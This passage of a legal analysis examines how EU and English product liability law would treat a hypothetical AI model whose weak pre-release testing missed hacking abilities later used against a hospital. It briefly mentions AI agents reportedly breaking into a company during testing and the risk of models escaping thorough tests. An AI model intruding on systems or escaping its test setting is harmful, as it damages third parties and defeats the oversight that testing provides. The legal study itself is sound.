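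The developer can also argue, less convincingly, that the duty protects society as a whole. The Council of the European Union (2026) describes the Act as protecting "public interests as regards health, safety and fundamental rights", and the text links the Act to traditional product safety legislation only for certain high-risk systems. But public health consists largely of the health of individual people, and many ordinary safety rules also protect the public in general.

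The wording therefore favours the developer, although the purpose favours the patient, so she would be unwise to depend on winning. She could improve her position by relying on another part of the same duty, the Act's requirement that these providers reduce serious risks. If the model went on sale with inadequate safeguards, a court could find a breach of that requirement in the product itself. But she would then need evidence of what the model could do and how weak its safeguards were, which is nearly what she would need to prove a defect without any presumption.

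The General Product Safety Regulation, the EU's general law on consumer product safety, has the same drawback. Recital 46 of the Directive names it, and *Recital 166* to the AI Act relies on it to help keep non-high-risk AI systems safe. Its basic requirement is that products be safe, so to prove a breach the patient would have to prove that the model was unsafe.

Breaching the Code of Practice does not by itself trigger the presumption, because the Code is voluntary and Article 10(2)(b) covers only mandatory requirements. A signatory's promise to minimise under-elicitation can still help the patient, because it is some evidence of what the industry considers adequate. A court may therefore conclude from the single attempts that the developer also breached the Act. If the developer advertised its signature, the promise also affects what the public may expect of the model. A developer that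 never signed the Code still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

The Commission might investigate before the patient's case comes to trial and find that the developer breached the Act. In competition law, an EU regulation expressly forbids national courts to contradict the Commission's infringement decisions, and the EU's 2022 laws on digital markets and online platforms contain similar clauses. Neither the AI Act nor the Directive has such a clause. A civil court would still find it difficult to ignore the decision, because only the EU's own courts can declare a Commission decision invalid, and a national judge who thought it unlawful would have to refer the question to them. The patient could therefore probably treat the breach as established.

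Even if the Commission decided that the company tested badly, the civil court would still have to decide whether the testing duty is a product safety requirement and whether it protects patients. If either answer is no, the patient has to prove the defect in another way. Under recital 34, courts should take interventions by authorities into account, but an intervention does not create a presumption by itself. Waiting for the Commission is also risky, because the patient has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

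### Obvious malfunction

Under Article 10(2)(c), the court presumes that a product was defective if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, either during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. This presumption is for cases in which nobody could seriously dispute the defect, such as recital 46's example of a glass bottle that explodes. Wagner (2022), writing about the draft Directive, expected the presumption to be particularly important for digital products, because it covers a product that doesn't behave as its software was supposed to make it behave.

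The presumption for obvious malfunctions does little for the patient. A model that finds a weakness in a hospital's network at an attacker's request has done the task competently. If a university team needs repeated attempts at forty tasks to reveal the problem, it is hardly obvious. Breaking into a hospital's network is also unlawful and not an ordinary circumstance.

She could answer that the developer trained the model to refuse such requests, so helping the attacker departed from the intended behaviour and was, on Wagner's description, a malfunction. This argument is good if the attacker asked plainly and the model complied at once despite a published promise that it would refuse, but weaker if the attacker spent hundreds of messages disguising the request. In either case, the recital's limit to lawful behaviour is hard to overcome.

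The presumption would work for a different accident, such as one where a hospital technician asked the model to check the backups and it shut down the network instead. The use would be lawful and the malfunction obvious. But nobody would need a hacking test to show what went wrong, and under-elicitation would hardly matter to the case.

### What courts could already infer

A court can sometimes infer a defect from indirect evidence without relying on a presumption. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 66/2017* (2017) summarises the leading case, *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15). Mr W was vaccinated against hepatitis B between late 1998 and mid-1999, fell ill in August 1999 and was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis in 2000. He and his family sued the manufacturer in 2006. There was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease, and the Paris Court of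 Appeal dismissed the claim.

The EU Court held that national courts may nevertheless rely on "serious, specific and consistent evidence". Here, that could include the short time between vaccination and illness, the lack of any personal or family history of the disease, and a significant number of similar reports. But the defect must appear to be the most plausible explanation once the court has considered the manufacturer's evidence, and the claimant still bears the burden of proof. The Court also barred national legislatures and courts from treating causation as automatically established when a claimant proves certain predetermined facts.

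In *C-621/15*, Smillie, Eccleston-Turner and Cooper accuse the Court of distorting scientific knowledge. Their criticism has less force in an elicitation dispute because the test, unlike Mr W's vaccination, can be repeated. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the forty tasks, provided the developer has not retired that version.

The patient's equivalent evidence would be the university's score, traces of the model's work on the hospital's systems, and reports of other attacks by people who used the same model. A court could find a defect from these together, but it could not adopt a rule that a model is defective whenever a later score is six times the published one. *Sanofi Pasteur* banned such rules for causation, and the same result follows for defects because the Directive forbids member states to create rules stricter than its own.

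### Excessive difficulty and a likely defect

Article 10(4) requires a court to presume a defect if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but, despite the disclosure of evidence, faces excessive difficulties in proving it, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.

The first condition suits AI cases because recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. The patient must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty, explain the AI system's specific characteristics, or show how they make her case harder. The developer can contest all of this.

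The developer will probably argue that proof can't be very difficult if a few university researchers could rerun the tasks. But the difficulty depends on what remains unproved. The university showed that the public version can solve practice tasks. A live hospital network is different, as the developer's expert will say, and nobody can safely repeat the attack on one. An outsider would also struggle to find out whether better safeguards would have stopped the attacker without ruining the model for legitimate users.

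Article 10(4) requires that the difficulty of proof remain "despite the disclosure of evidence", so it is most useful when the developer hands over everything it has and the records still don't settle the dispute. If the developer withholds evidence, the presumption for non-disclosure already applies, and if it discloses detailed logs, they may make proof possible. The records could easily be inconclusive in the worked case, where the developer may have only transcripts of single attempts.

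Article 10(4) is less help in deciding how much safety the public may expect, which the court has to do before it can say whether a defect is likely. If the court accepts the comparison with the kitchen knife, even a perfect hacking score would not make the model defective.

### Is the likelihood test circular?

To be excused from proving a defect, the patient must show that one is likely, which seems close to proving it. Wagner raised a version of this objection to the draft. He suspected that there might be no grounds for thinking a product is probably defective if it has neither malfunctioned nor broken any rule and the manufacturer has disclosed everything. If so, in his view, the legislature should drop the provision.

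An elicitation dispute is a counterexample. The model did what the attacker asked, the court may decide that the testing duty is not a product safety requirement, and the developer may have disclosed every transcript. The university's result of 24 out of 40 is still available as evidence. It comes from outside the company, and none of the other presumptions depends on it.

Wagner also thought that the draft's presumption was really a lower standard of proof, and that "likely" should mean more likely than not. On that reading, the test is not circular in a country that normally requires near-certainty, because the claimant meets a lower standard and the court treats her as if she had met the higher one. Recital 48 supports him, since it explains the rule by the high degree of probability that national laws often require.

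In a country where the ordinary standard of proof is already "more likely than not", a claimant who meets the condition has proved her case without needing the presumption. McCann FitzGerald, an Irish law firm, criticised the draft on this ground in its *Irish Product Liability Update* (2023), because the draft seemed to set the same test as the 1985 directive. Freshfields, another law firm, reads "likely" as a lower standard than probability and warns that the presumptions may reverse the burden of proof in practice.

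The choice between these readings matters much more in Germany than in Ireland. In the table below, the patient has shown excessive difficulty, the judge has heard both sides, and each country applies its ordinary standard of proof to the developer's rebuttal. The 35% is only an example of a lower threshold.

| The judge's estimate that the model is defective | Who wins on defectiveness under the ordinary rule | If "likely" means over 50% | If "likely" means over 35% |
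|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 60% | Developer | Patient | Patient |
| Germany, 40% | Developer | Developer | Patient |
| Ireland, 60% | Patient | Patient | Patient |
| Ireland, 40% | Developer | Developer | Developer |

An Irish judge who puts the chance of a defect at 40% thinks that the model is probably not defective, so the developer has rebutted the presumption. The lower threshold would help an Irish patient only if the evidence were evenly balanced. A German judge with the same view would have to find for the patient despite thinking that the model is probably not defective, because German law requires near-certainty for rebuttal and a 60% chance that the model is sound falls far short of that. Recital 48 describes the rule as avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof, so Wagner's reading seems the better one.

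Even on his reading, Article 10(4) could decide the worked case in Germany. Given the university's score, incomplete logs and two experts who disagree, a judge might well think a defect more likely than not and still have reasonable doubts. A Mondaq commentary on the German draft, which adopts the same two conditions, notes that claimants formally keep the burden of proof but that in many cases the defendant may have to rebut the presumption. Freshfields fears that judges will find a case "excessively" difficult to avoid hearing the technical evidence. A developer could reduce that risk by presenting its own logs clearly, since a judge who can follow them has less reason to call the case too difficult.

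The patient would gain much less from Article 10(4) in Ireland, but she would also need it less. McCann FitzGerald points out that Irish claimants could already get documents from the defendant and call their own experts, whereas in most other EU countries claimants had no such access to documents and only the court could call experts.

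## Causation, rebuttal and the undiscoverable-defect defence

Even if the court finds or presumes the model was defective, the patient still has to show the defect caused her injury. Doctors and hospital staff can give evidence that the attack delayed her treatment and that the delay injured her. It is much harder for her to show that the model's weak safeguards made a difference to the attack, because she may never see the attacker's exchanges with the model.

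The Directive requires a court to presume causation if the damage is typical of the defect, or if causation is likely but excessively difficult to prove.

### Damage typical of the defect

Under Article 10(3), courts presume causation once the claimant has established a defect and her damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". Under recital 47, courts should decide what is typical mainly by looking at similar cases. If a car with defective brakes runs into the car in front, for example, its driver should not have to prove that working brakes would have stopped it in time.

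Whether the damage is typical of the defect depends largely on how the court describes the defect. A disabled hospital network is typical damage if the court finds that the model gave strangers effective help with breaking into networks, but hardly any damage is typical if the court finds only that the model answered some requests it should have refused. The patient should therefore ask for a specific finding. The developer might reply that a network attack typically causes lost data and downtime rather than bodily injury, but delayed treatment is a predictable result of shutting down a hospital's computers.

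A court will probably expect the patient to prove that the attacker used this model, for instance with a police report, before it presumes that the defect caused the harm. Read literally, Article 10(3) might excuse the patient from proving this. That reading can't be right, because the victims of any hospital hack could then sue the developer of any defective model. The problem doesn't arise with cars, because it's clear which car was in the crash.

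It is also unclear whether a presumed defect counts as an established one. If the court presumes a defect because the developer refused to disclose its logs, the patient will also want to rely on the presumption of causation. The developer will object that it could then be liable without proof of either defect or causation. The patient has the better argument, because a presumed fact counts as proved until the developer rebuts it. Article 10(4) also lets a court presume both facts in the same case, so the EU legislature evidently accepted that combination.

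### When causation is too hard to prove

Under Article 10(4), the court must presume causation if the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving it and shows that it is likely. Recital 48 gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The patient's difficulty is simpler, since she mainly needs to know what the model told the attacker. But the article mentions technical and scientific complexity only "in particular", so other difficulties should count too. For example, if the developer routinely deletes conversations after a month, she may have no way to find out what the model contributed.

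The developer might instead have the conversations and withhold them. The presumption for non-disclosure covers only the defect, and the developer might argue that Article 10(4) doesn't apply either, because the difficulties must exist "despite the disclosure of evidence". Accepting that argument would reward the developer for disobeying the court. A more sensible reading is that the patient has to use the disclosure procedure before she claims difficulty, and she has done so. If courts accept this reading, a developer gains much less by withholding evidence of causation.

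Under recital 48, the defect must be "a likely cause" of the damage, so it need not be the only one. The patient could meet this condition with traces of the model's work on the hospital's systems and expert evidence that ordinary safeguards would probably have stopped the attacker.

Some countries may make the presumption easier to use. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts leave out the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulties might be enough. A defendant could argue that this gives claimants more protection than the Directive allows. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that on 19 November a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a new law that eases the rules of proof. The proposed start date is 1 January 2027, before the model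 in the worked case is released.

### The attacker's share of the blame

Under Article 13(1), the developer's liability to the patient stays the same when a defect and a third party's act or omission both caused the damage. This largely answers the argument the developer will make, that a criminal caused the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability in a product, but the article covers any act or omission by a third party.

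The hospital is also a third party, so even if it ignored a security update for months, the patient can still recover her full loss from the developer. The developer may then be able to claim a contribution from the hospital or the attacker under national law. A court can reduce the patient's compensation only for her own fault or that of someone she is responsible for, which does not include the hospital.

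However, Article 13(1) applies only if the defect was one of the causes, so the developer can still argue that the attack would have succeeded without the model. The article also doesn't help the hospital, which has to sue for negligence and so depends on national rules about when a crime relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

### Why negligence claims need a longer chain

In a negligence claim, the hospital has to show that the developer's carelessness caused its loss. If the careless act was running a weak test, the hospital must prove that a better test would have found the capability, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that this action would have prevented the attack.

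Suppose the judge puts the probability of the first at 0.8. If the test had found the capability, the probability that the developer would have acted is 0.7. If it had acted, the probability that the attack would have failed is 0.6. The probability that the whole chain holds is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336.

Each link is more likely than not, but there is only about a one-in-three chance that better testing would have prevented the hospital's loss, so the hospital fails on the balance of probabilities. Three equally strong links would each need a probability of about 0.8 for the probability of the whole chain to exceed one half.

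A judge who ruled on each link separately might reach the opposite result, finding each one more likely than not and deciding for the hospital. But causation is a single question, and it would be odd to hold that the weak test caused the loss if the judge thought it probably hadn't.

The claim can still succeed with better evidence. The university's result might raise the first probability to 0.95, and an internal policy requiring the developer to block hacking requests above a certain score might do the same for the second. The probability that all three links hold would then be about 0.54, even if the third stayed at 0.6. Internal documents are therefore very important to the hospital, but it may have no right to them.

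Under the Directive, the patient has to prove that the defect caused the damage. To do so, she must show that the attack would probably have failed if the model had been as safe as the public was entitled to expect. She doesn't have to show what better testing would have found or what managers would have done about it. If the judge puts the probability that the attack would have failed at 0.6, she has proved causation in Ireland. She has not proved it in Germany, but she can rely on Article 10(4) there if "likely" means more likely than not.

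The two figures of 0.6 measure slightly different things. The hospital's figure depends on the safeguards this developer would have added, which might have been cheap and weak. The patient's figure depends on the safeguards the public is entitled to expect, which could be stronger. The patient must also prove a defect or have one presumed, which the calculation leaves out.

The patient could also bring a negligence claim, although Faegre Drinker said in June that it was unsettled whether German claimants could combine the two. She would rarely want to, unless she needed compensation for a loss the Directive doesn't cover.

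### What would rebut each presumption

Article 10(5) lets the developer rebut every presumption but does not specify how strong its evidence must be, so national standards of proof will presumably apply.

The developer can also dispute the conditions of a presumption instead of the presumed fact, which is often easier. If the developer argues that the damage was not typical of the defect, the patient has to persuade the court that it was. Once the court accepts that, the developer has to prove that the defect did not cause the damage.

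The following evidence could disprove the presumed fact in the worked case. The row on obvious malfunction uses the example of a technician who asks the model to check a hospital's backups.

| What the court presumes, and why | Evidence that could rebut it |
|---|---|
| A defect, because the developer withheld evidence | Thorough tests of the released version, with its safeguards, in which it gave attackers no serious help |
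| A defect, because the model broke a mandatory safety rule | Proof that the model was safe despite the breach, such as an outside team's finding that its safeguards blocked requests like the attacker's |
| A defect, because of an obvious malfunction | Logs showing that the model gave a correct command and the hospital's own software carried it out wrongly |
| A defect, because one is likely but too hard to prove | Repeated attempts on a realistic copy of the hospital's network in which the public version failed |
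| Causation, because the damage is typical of the defect | Traces showing that the attacker got in with a stolen password and used a program written before the model's release |
| Causation, because it is likely but too hard to prove | The attacker's full exchanges, if the model refused or wrote code that did not work |

The original score of 4 out of 40 would not rebut any of these presumptions, because the test was too weak. A developer that under-elicited its model before release may therefore have to test it properly for the first time during the lawsuit, and a result that confirms the university's would strengthen the patient's case.

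A developer might also show that the attacker could have used a rival's model. Whether this helps depends partly on national law, since the Directive does not define a causal link. Such evidence shows only that the attacker had an alternative. The developer would also need evidence that the attacker would have switched and succeeded, such as a conversation in which the rival model had already produced working code.

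### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

The weak test matters again if the developer relies on the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). Under this defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. An English judgment reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* calls the 1985 directive's version an "escape clause" from liability that was strict but not absolute.

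The Barcelona legal scholar Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces the undiscoverable-defect defence to the thalidomide scandal. By his account, a German laboratory began selling the drug in 1957 without animal or human trials, and about 4,000 babies were born with malformations. A 1976 draft directive would have made manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have found. The European Parliament proposed an exemption in 1979, and the 1985 directive adopted the defence as a compromise but let member states exclude it.

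The leading case on what counts as discoverable is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), C-300/95. A British law of 1987 had worded the defence differently from the directive, making it depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a producer could escape liability by taking its industry's standard precautions.

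The Court dismissed the Commission's case because no British judgment had read the law that way, and the law itself required judges to follow the directive. But it also explained that the producer must prove that the most advanced knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The industry's practices and safety standards do not settle the matter, nor does what the producer actually knew. The most advanced knowledge counts against the producer only if it was "accessible", a word the Court left national courts to interpret. Recital 52 of the new Directive states the test in similar terms.

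In the worked case, the developer's engineer may testify that single-attempt tests were common in March 2027. That could help the developer defend a negligence claim, but it does not establish the defence under Article 11(1)(e), even if every competitor tested the same way.

### Published, secret and later methods

The defect was discoverable if published elicitation methods would have revealed the capability. The university used common tools and extra attempts, which Wei and colleagues had recommended in 2025. The defence concerns what people knew how to find, so it should not matter that nobody had yet applied those methods to this model, and the developer would almost certainly lose.

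The developer could argue that nobody can try every published method, but neither Article 11(1)(e) nor the Court's judgment mentions cost. That omission makes no difference for hacking tests that cost a few thousand dollars, but it would matter if a capability appeared only after millions of dollars of extra training. The developer could argue that knowledge is not accessible if it is extremely expensive to use. The wording goes against this argument, since the knowledge of how to do the training would be public, but a national court might be sympathetic.

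If the method for bringing out the capability was a secret known only to a rival company or an intelligence agency, it was probably not accessible and the defence could succeed. A method that a specialist testing firm keeps secret but sells as a service is more accessible, because the developer could have hired the firm. If the developer itself had the secret method and did not use it, a court should reject the defence. Although the developer's own knowledge is not the test, it could hardly claim that it had no access to a method it owned.

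Elicitation techniques often appear first in blog posts or online forums rather than journals. These posts should count towards the state of technical knowledge if outsiders can read them, because the Court did not restrict the kind of knowledge or the industry it comes from. Language is a weaker excuse for missing a source than it used to be because, as Izquierdo Grau notes, machine translation and AI have made the world's technical knowledge easier to reach. A technique that criminals share in a private chat group would probably not count.

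A harder question is how specific the knowledge must be. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a case about blood infected with hepatitis C, the English High Court held that the defence was unavailable because the risk was already known, even if no test could yet find the virus in a particular bag. By analogy, the patient could argue that developers have long known that models may have hacking abilities that weak tests miss, so even a secret method would not give this developer the defence. The analogy is imperfect because doctors knew that some of the blood was infected, whereas a developer may not know that its model has the ability. If general awareness of hidden abilities were enough to rule out the defence, no AI developer could use it. The ruling does not bind courts in the EU.

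Izquierdo Grau reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that unpredictability is an inherent and therefore known risk of AI products, so manufacturers should not be able to treat it as unknown. This argument is persuasive when a developer says only that models are unpredictable, but less so when the developer can identify a specific method, prove that nobody had it at the time, and show that every known method failed to reveal the defect.

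The developer bears the burden of persuasion on this defence, so the patient doesn't need a special rule presuming what an omitted test would have shown. The developer would have to test the version it released with the methods available at the relevant time and show that they missed the capability. If it has deleted that version and the experts disagree about what the tests would have shown, the defence fails.

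### Discoveries made after release

Under the 1985 directive, the court looked at the state of knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation. For the new defence, it also looks at the state of knowledge while the product was within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards at any time, so it normally keeps control until it withdraws the model.

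If the university had used a method invented in July 2027, nobody could have found the defect at the release in March, but anyone who read the new research could have found it by August, before the attack. Article 11(1)(e) is awkward to apply here because it refers to knowledge when the product came onto the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A developer might claim that "or" lets it choose the earlier date.

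Recital 52 supports the patient's reading, because it mentions only the period of control. That reading also fits the rest of the Directive better, since a developer that could choose March would have less reason to follow new research and update its safeguards. On her reading, the developer would have to prove that the defect stayed undiscoverable throughout the relevant period. It could not do so once the university had published its result, even if it had no time to design a fix, because the defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable.

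Izquierdo Grau, writing about the 2022 draft, concludes that a manufacturer cannot use the defence for digital products that remain under its control. That seems too strong, because a developer can still satisfy the wording of Article 11(1)(e) if no accessible method could have revealed the capability before the attack did. He is right that this will be rare, because the developer's control may last for years while elicitation methods keep improving.

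It is less clear whether a developer controls a model that users have downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version but can't force anyone to install it, and an attacker would have good reason to keep the old one. The developer may still have control in the legal sense, because the definition requires only the ability to supply updates. But it could argue that an optional update gives it no real power over the copies already in use.

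The developer might also argue that the model was safe in March and became dangerous only when others published better tools for it. Article 11(1)(c) protects a manufacturer if the defect probably arose after release. But Article 11(2) removes that protection if the defect results from software within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. If stronger safeguards would have dealt with the new tools, this defence will probably fail too.

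### Countries without the defence

Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the development-risk defence, provided they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Faegre Drinker reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. If Finnish law governed the patient's claim, the developer would be liable for the defect even if no method could have revealed it.

Other restrictions on the undiscoverable-defect defence are unrelated to hacking. Hungary limits the defence for medicines, and the German bill excludes it for genetic engineering products. The Czech, Danish, Dutch and Swedish drafts keep it.

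A member state could also introduce a new exclusion for AI models. It would have to limit the exclusion to specific categories of products, justify it by a public interest such as public security, and show that it is proportionate. It would also have to notify the Commission and wait six months, unless the Commission gave its opinion sooner. A country that had to wait the full six months would have needed to notify the Commission by September 2026 to have the exclusion in force when the developer released its model in March 2027.

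## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the English reform proposals

The hospital in the worked case cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, so it has to prove every element of a negligence claim under national law. The *AI Liability Directive*, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made some of those elements easier to prove. In October 2026 the Law Commission, an independent public body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, proposed making defects easier to prove there. Its consultation is still open.

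### What the 2022 proposal contained

The proposal covered non-contractual claims based on fault. Article 1, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, limits the disclosure rules to high-risk AI systems but applies the burden-of-proof rules to damage caused by any AI system. National law would still have determined the standard of proof and which losses a victim could recover.

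Under the AI Act, whether a system is "high-risk" depends mostly on its purpose. Examples include software that screens job applicants and software that ranks emergency calls.

The withdrawn directive would have allowed a victim to ask a court to order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. The conditions, as the European Parliament summarised them, closely resemble those in Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive. Both require a plausible claim and a proportionate order, for example. But the victim could have applied before suing, provided the company had already refused her request. A court could also have ordered a company to preserve evidence, which Article 9 does not mention. This power would have been valuable in an elicitation dispute, where the test logs may not survive.

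If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. EU Law Analysis (2023), a legal blog, describes this presumption as rebuttable and limited to high-risk systems. It suits a dispute about testing better than the presumed defect in Article 10(2)(a) does, because if a claimant had sought the test settings to prove careless testing, the court would have presumed that the testing was careless.

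The proposal also contained a presumption of causation. Under Article 4, a court would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, if the claimant met three conditions:

- The defendant breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The claimant had to prove this unless the court already presumed it because of a refusal to disclose.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach influenced the output.
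- The claimant proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

The defendant could rebut the presumption, for example by proving that something else caused the damage (European Commission, *Questions and answers*, 2022).

For providers of high-risk systems, only certain breaches met the first condition. They concerned the quality of training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and failure to correct a known problem. Weak testing was not on the list, although the court had to take the provider's risk management into account. A claimant who could prove that a test was poor would therefore also have had to show a listed breach, such as inadequate security.

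### Would it have covered a general-purpose model?

The disclosure rules probably would not have covered the model in the worked case, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose and helping people with computer code is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. This would have been different if the attacker had used a system for ranking emergency calls that another company had built with the model.

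The presumption of causation could have applied, since it also covered other AI systems, but for those the court first had to find that proving the causal link was excessively difficult for the claimant. Recital 28 of the proposal connected this difficulty to features such as autonomy and opacity, which make it hard to explain a system's inner workings. The developer would say that the hospital's difficulty is different, because the hospital cannot find out how managers would have reacted to a higher score.

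The European Commission wrote the proposal before the AI Act included separate duties for general-purpose models, so its treatment of those models might have changed before adoption. The Council of the EU's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) is a later version that Commission staff adapted to the final AI Act. In a study for the European Parliament that year, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI.

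### What the hospital would have gained

If a court had accepted that the hospital's difficulties were excessive, the hospital would then have had to show that the developer breached a duty aimed at preventing this kind of damage. The obvious candidate is the AI Act's duty to evaluate the most capable models. That duty binds the company and not the product, which is a problem for the patient under Article 10(2)(b) but would not have been one for the hospital, because fault depends on what the company did. The hospital would still have had to argue that the duty exists to protect hospitals as well as the general public.

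In the earlier calculation, the hospital lost because its whole chain had a probability of only 0.336. The presumption would have covered everything between the weak test and the model's output. That includes the first two links (that a better test would have found the capability, and that the developer would then have acted) and part of the third, that this action would have stopped the attack. The third link's probability of 0.6 reflects doubt about both whether new safeguards would have blocked the output and whether the attacker would have failed without it. The hospital would have had to prove only that the attacker would have failed without the output. Even if all the remaining doubt is about the attacker, a probability of 0.6 is enough in Ireland, but not in Germany. The proposal also had nothing like Article 10(4) to help the hospital prove the link between output and damage.

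The developer would have found the presumption awkward to rebut. It could have argued that its managers would have released the model even with a higher score, but releasing a model despite a known danger may well be more negligent than failing to notice the danger.

The proposal would still have excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then decided to act on it (recital 15). It therefore would not have helped the hospital if the model explained a technique and the attacker carried it out, much as the patient may fail under the *Krone* rule on inaccurate information. The proposal also left each country's rules on recoverable loss unchanged. German negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial loss, so a German hospital would have needed to show damage to its systems or data to recover lost revenue.

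The proposal would have more clearly helped other victims whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The European Commission's examples were a company that uses recruitment software improperly and a drone operator that ignores the instructions for delivering parcels. In both, the defendant used the AI system but did not make it. A rejected job applicant has also suffered no injury or property damage, so she has no product liability claim against anyone. Both examples involve disclosure about high-risk systems, where the proposal was strongest.

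### The withdrawal and the 2026 debate

The European Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, saying that it foresaw no agreement and would assess whether to propose something else. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) places the withdrawal within a wider drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Neither reason concerns whether victims can prove negligence without help.

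The European Parliament discussed the subject again on 22 October 2026, in a debate about global rules for AI. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that the law holds its manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

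The phone charger argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Product Liability Directive already treats software and chargers alike. A patient injured by the model can sue its manufacturer. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is better. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links such incidents to the renewed calls for liability rules. The Directive would not compensate a company whose systems an AI agent entered during a test, because companies cannot claim under it. It also gives manufacturers a defence for products they have not yet put on the market.

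A liability rule for testing would need care, though. Strong elicitation means giving a model tools, time and fewer restrictions, which also makes an escape from the test more harmful. If developers were liable for accidents during tests but seldom for harm from problems that weak tests miss, some would test less thoroughly. Making them liable for both would avoid this and give them a reason to isolate their tests properly.

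Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and that the Socialists and Greens were "screaming for more regulation". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, had also said at a summit in Dublin that month that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. This is a reasonable argument about prevention, since a regulator that has only just received its powers should have a chance to use them. But it does not help the hospital, which would receive none of the money if the Commission used its power under the Act to fine a developer.

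The division is also less clear than the debate suggests. Jahangir's guest Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, counts Axel Voss, a centre-right politician, among the members who see gaps in the law. Stanciuc says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

The debate has no legal effect, because only the European Commission can propose a directive of this kind and it has not proposed a new one. If it revived the 2022 text unchanged, the hospital would still have no right to the developer's test logs, so supporters concerned with cases like this would need a different text.

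### What the Law Commission proposes

Product liability in England and Wales is based on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old EU directive of 1985. The Act covers "goods" and electricity, and it is doubtful whether a model accessed through a website is either. The claimant must prove the defect and the causal link on the balance of probabilities, without the help of a statutory presumption.

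The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) cites concerns about this regime from specialist lawyers, industry, consumer groups and insurers. The Commission's consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The project's official page, *Product liability*, lists the main proposals, which would treat software and AI systems as products however a company supplies them, make the destruction or corruption of data a recoverable loss, and keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products.

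The most important item on the list for elicitation disputes pairs a rebuttable presumption that a product is defective with a "risk-sharing mechanism", and ends with the words "in cases involving exceptional evidential difficulties". It is unclear whether that condition applies to both the presumption and the mechanism or only to the mechanism. The list also does not define those difficulties, state how strong a claimant's evidence must be, or explain how the parties would share the risk. The full consultation paper is the authoritative source for those details.

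The wording still allows some comparison with Article 10(4) of the Product Liability Directive, under which a court presumes a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove. The English list mentions a presumption of defect but not of causation. "Exceptional" also sounds narrower than "excessive", because a difficulty that every claimant faces can still be excessive. Whether it is exceptional depends on what it is compared with. Most AI cases would qualify if a judge compared them with claims about ordinary products such as kettles and ladders, but few would if the judge compared them with other AI cases.

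English claimants should also meet such difficulties less often. Each party to an English lawsuit must ordinarily disclose documents that damage its own case or support its opponent's. Courts can order disclosure before a lawsuit begins and from non-parties, so the patient could ask for an outside tester's notes or the hospital's security logs, neither of which Article 9 covers. She can also call her own expert. Difficulties will remain mostly where the records are gone or never existed, or where the experts cannot agree on what the records mean.

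### How sharing the risk could work

English courts normally award all of a loss or none of it. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for the lost chance, because he would probably not have been cured anyway. But a year later, in *Barker v Corus*, the same court held that employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos were each liable only for their share of the risk. Parliament quickly reversed this for mesothelioma, the cancer in that case, so that victims could recover in full from any one of the employers.

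A new mechanism could base damages on the probability of a defect. In the table below, the patient has lost £1 million and proved causation, and only the defect is in dispute. The last two columns illustrate what a presumption and a sharing rule might do, but they are not the Law Commission's design.

| The judge's estimate that the model is defective | Ordinary rule | Developer must disprove the defect | Loss shared by probability |
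|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £1 million | £1 million | £600,000 |
| 50% | Nothing | £1 million | £500,000 |
| 40% | Nothing | Nothing | £400,000 |

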